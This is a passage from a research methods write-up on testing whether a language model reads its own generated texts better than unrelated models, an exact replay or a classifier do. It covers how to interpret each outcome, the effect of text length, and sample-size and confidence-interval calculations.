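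| The writer and the unrelated models do equally well, above chance | The writer interprets the text as any capable reader would. Its report has no special value. |
| The writer and its close relative both beat the unrelated models | Similar probabilities or training help, and a relative can replace the writer. |
| The writer beats the same model reading pasted text, but not an exact replay | Having the text in its own turn helps the model. Anyone who can run the model can get the same benefit. |
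| The writer clearly beats an exact replay, or its answers follow the original setting after a swap | Information about the setting is reaching the model by another route, such as a system prompt that states it. |
| The classifier beats the writer | The classifier is the better tool for this kind of text. |

The result may depend on text length. If every reader is at chance on 25-token texts but the writer outperforms the others on 400-token texts, the null result from single sentences was probably due to a lack of usable evidence. If all the readers improve by similar amounts as the texts get longer, there is more reason to think that the writer has no advantage.

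### How many texts the test needs

Small differences in accuracy take many texts to detect. Suppose an outside reader is right 73% of the time, which is the share of story pairs that GPT-4's guesses put in the right order in Lovre's experiment, and the writer is right 78% of the time. For two accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of judgements needed in each condition is approximately

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

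The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Here the formula gives 1,156, or roughly 1,200 with a margin for unusable replies. The design above provides that many texts at each length if no prompt has to be dropped. Detecting a 10-point advantage would take about 270 judgements per condition, and detecting a 2-point advantage would take about 7,500.

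By the same formula, Song and colleagues' 324 sentences per writer were enough to detect a difference of about 11 percentage points between two conditions near 50%. Combining all four writers would lower this to between 5 and 6 points.

The formula assumes each condition uses different texts. If the writer and the outsider judge the same texts, the test can use fewer of them, because only the texts on which exactly one of the two is right affect the comparison. For example, if the writer alone is right on 10% of the texts and the outsider alone on 5%, about 470 texts are enough to detect the same 5-point advantage. If their mistakes are unrelated, the writer and the outsider will disagree much more often, and the test will still need nearly 1,200 texts.

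A reader's judgements of several stories from the same prompt may not be fully independent. If the reader's successes on those stories have a correlation of 0.1, using four stories per prompt raises the required sample size by 30%, from 1,200 to 1,560.

The experimenter should also choose the main comparison in advance. With five outside readers and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one spurious difference could be as high as 25%. The most useful comparison is probably with the best practical outside reader. The experimenter can identify that reader in a trial run on separate prompts.

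If the writer and the outsider get the same score, the experimenter should still report the range of differences consistent with the data. With 1,200 separate texts in each condition and both readers right 73% of the time, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3.6 to +3.6 points. A test of this size can rule out a 5-point advantage for the writer, but not a 2-point one.
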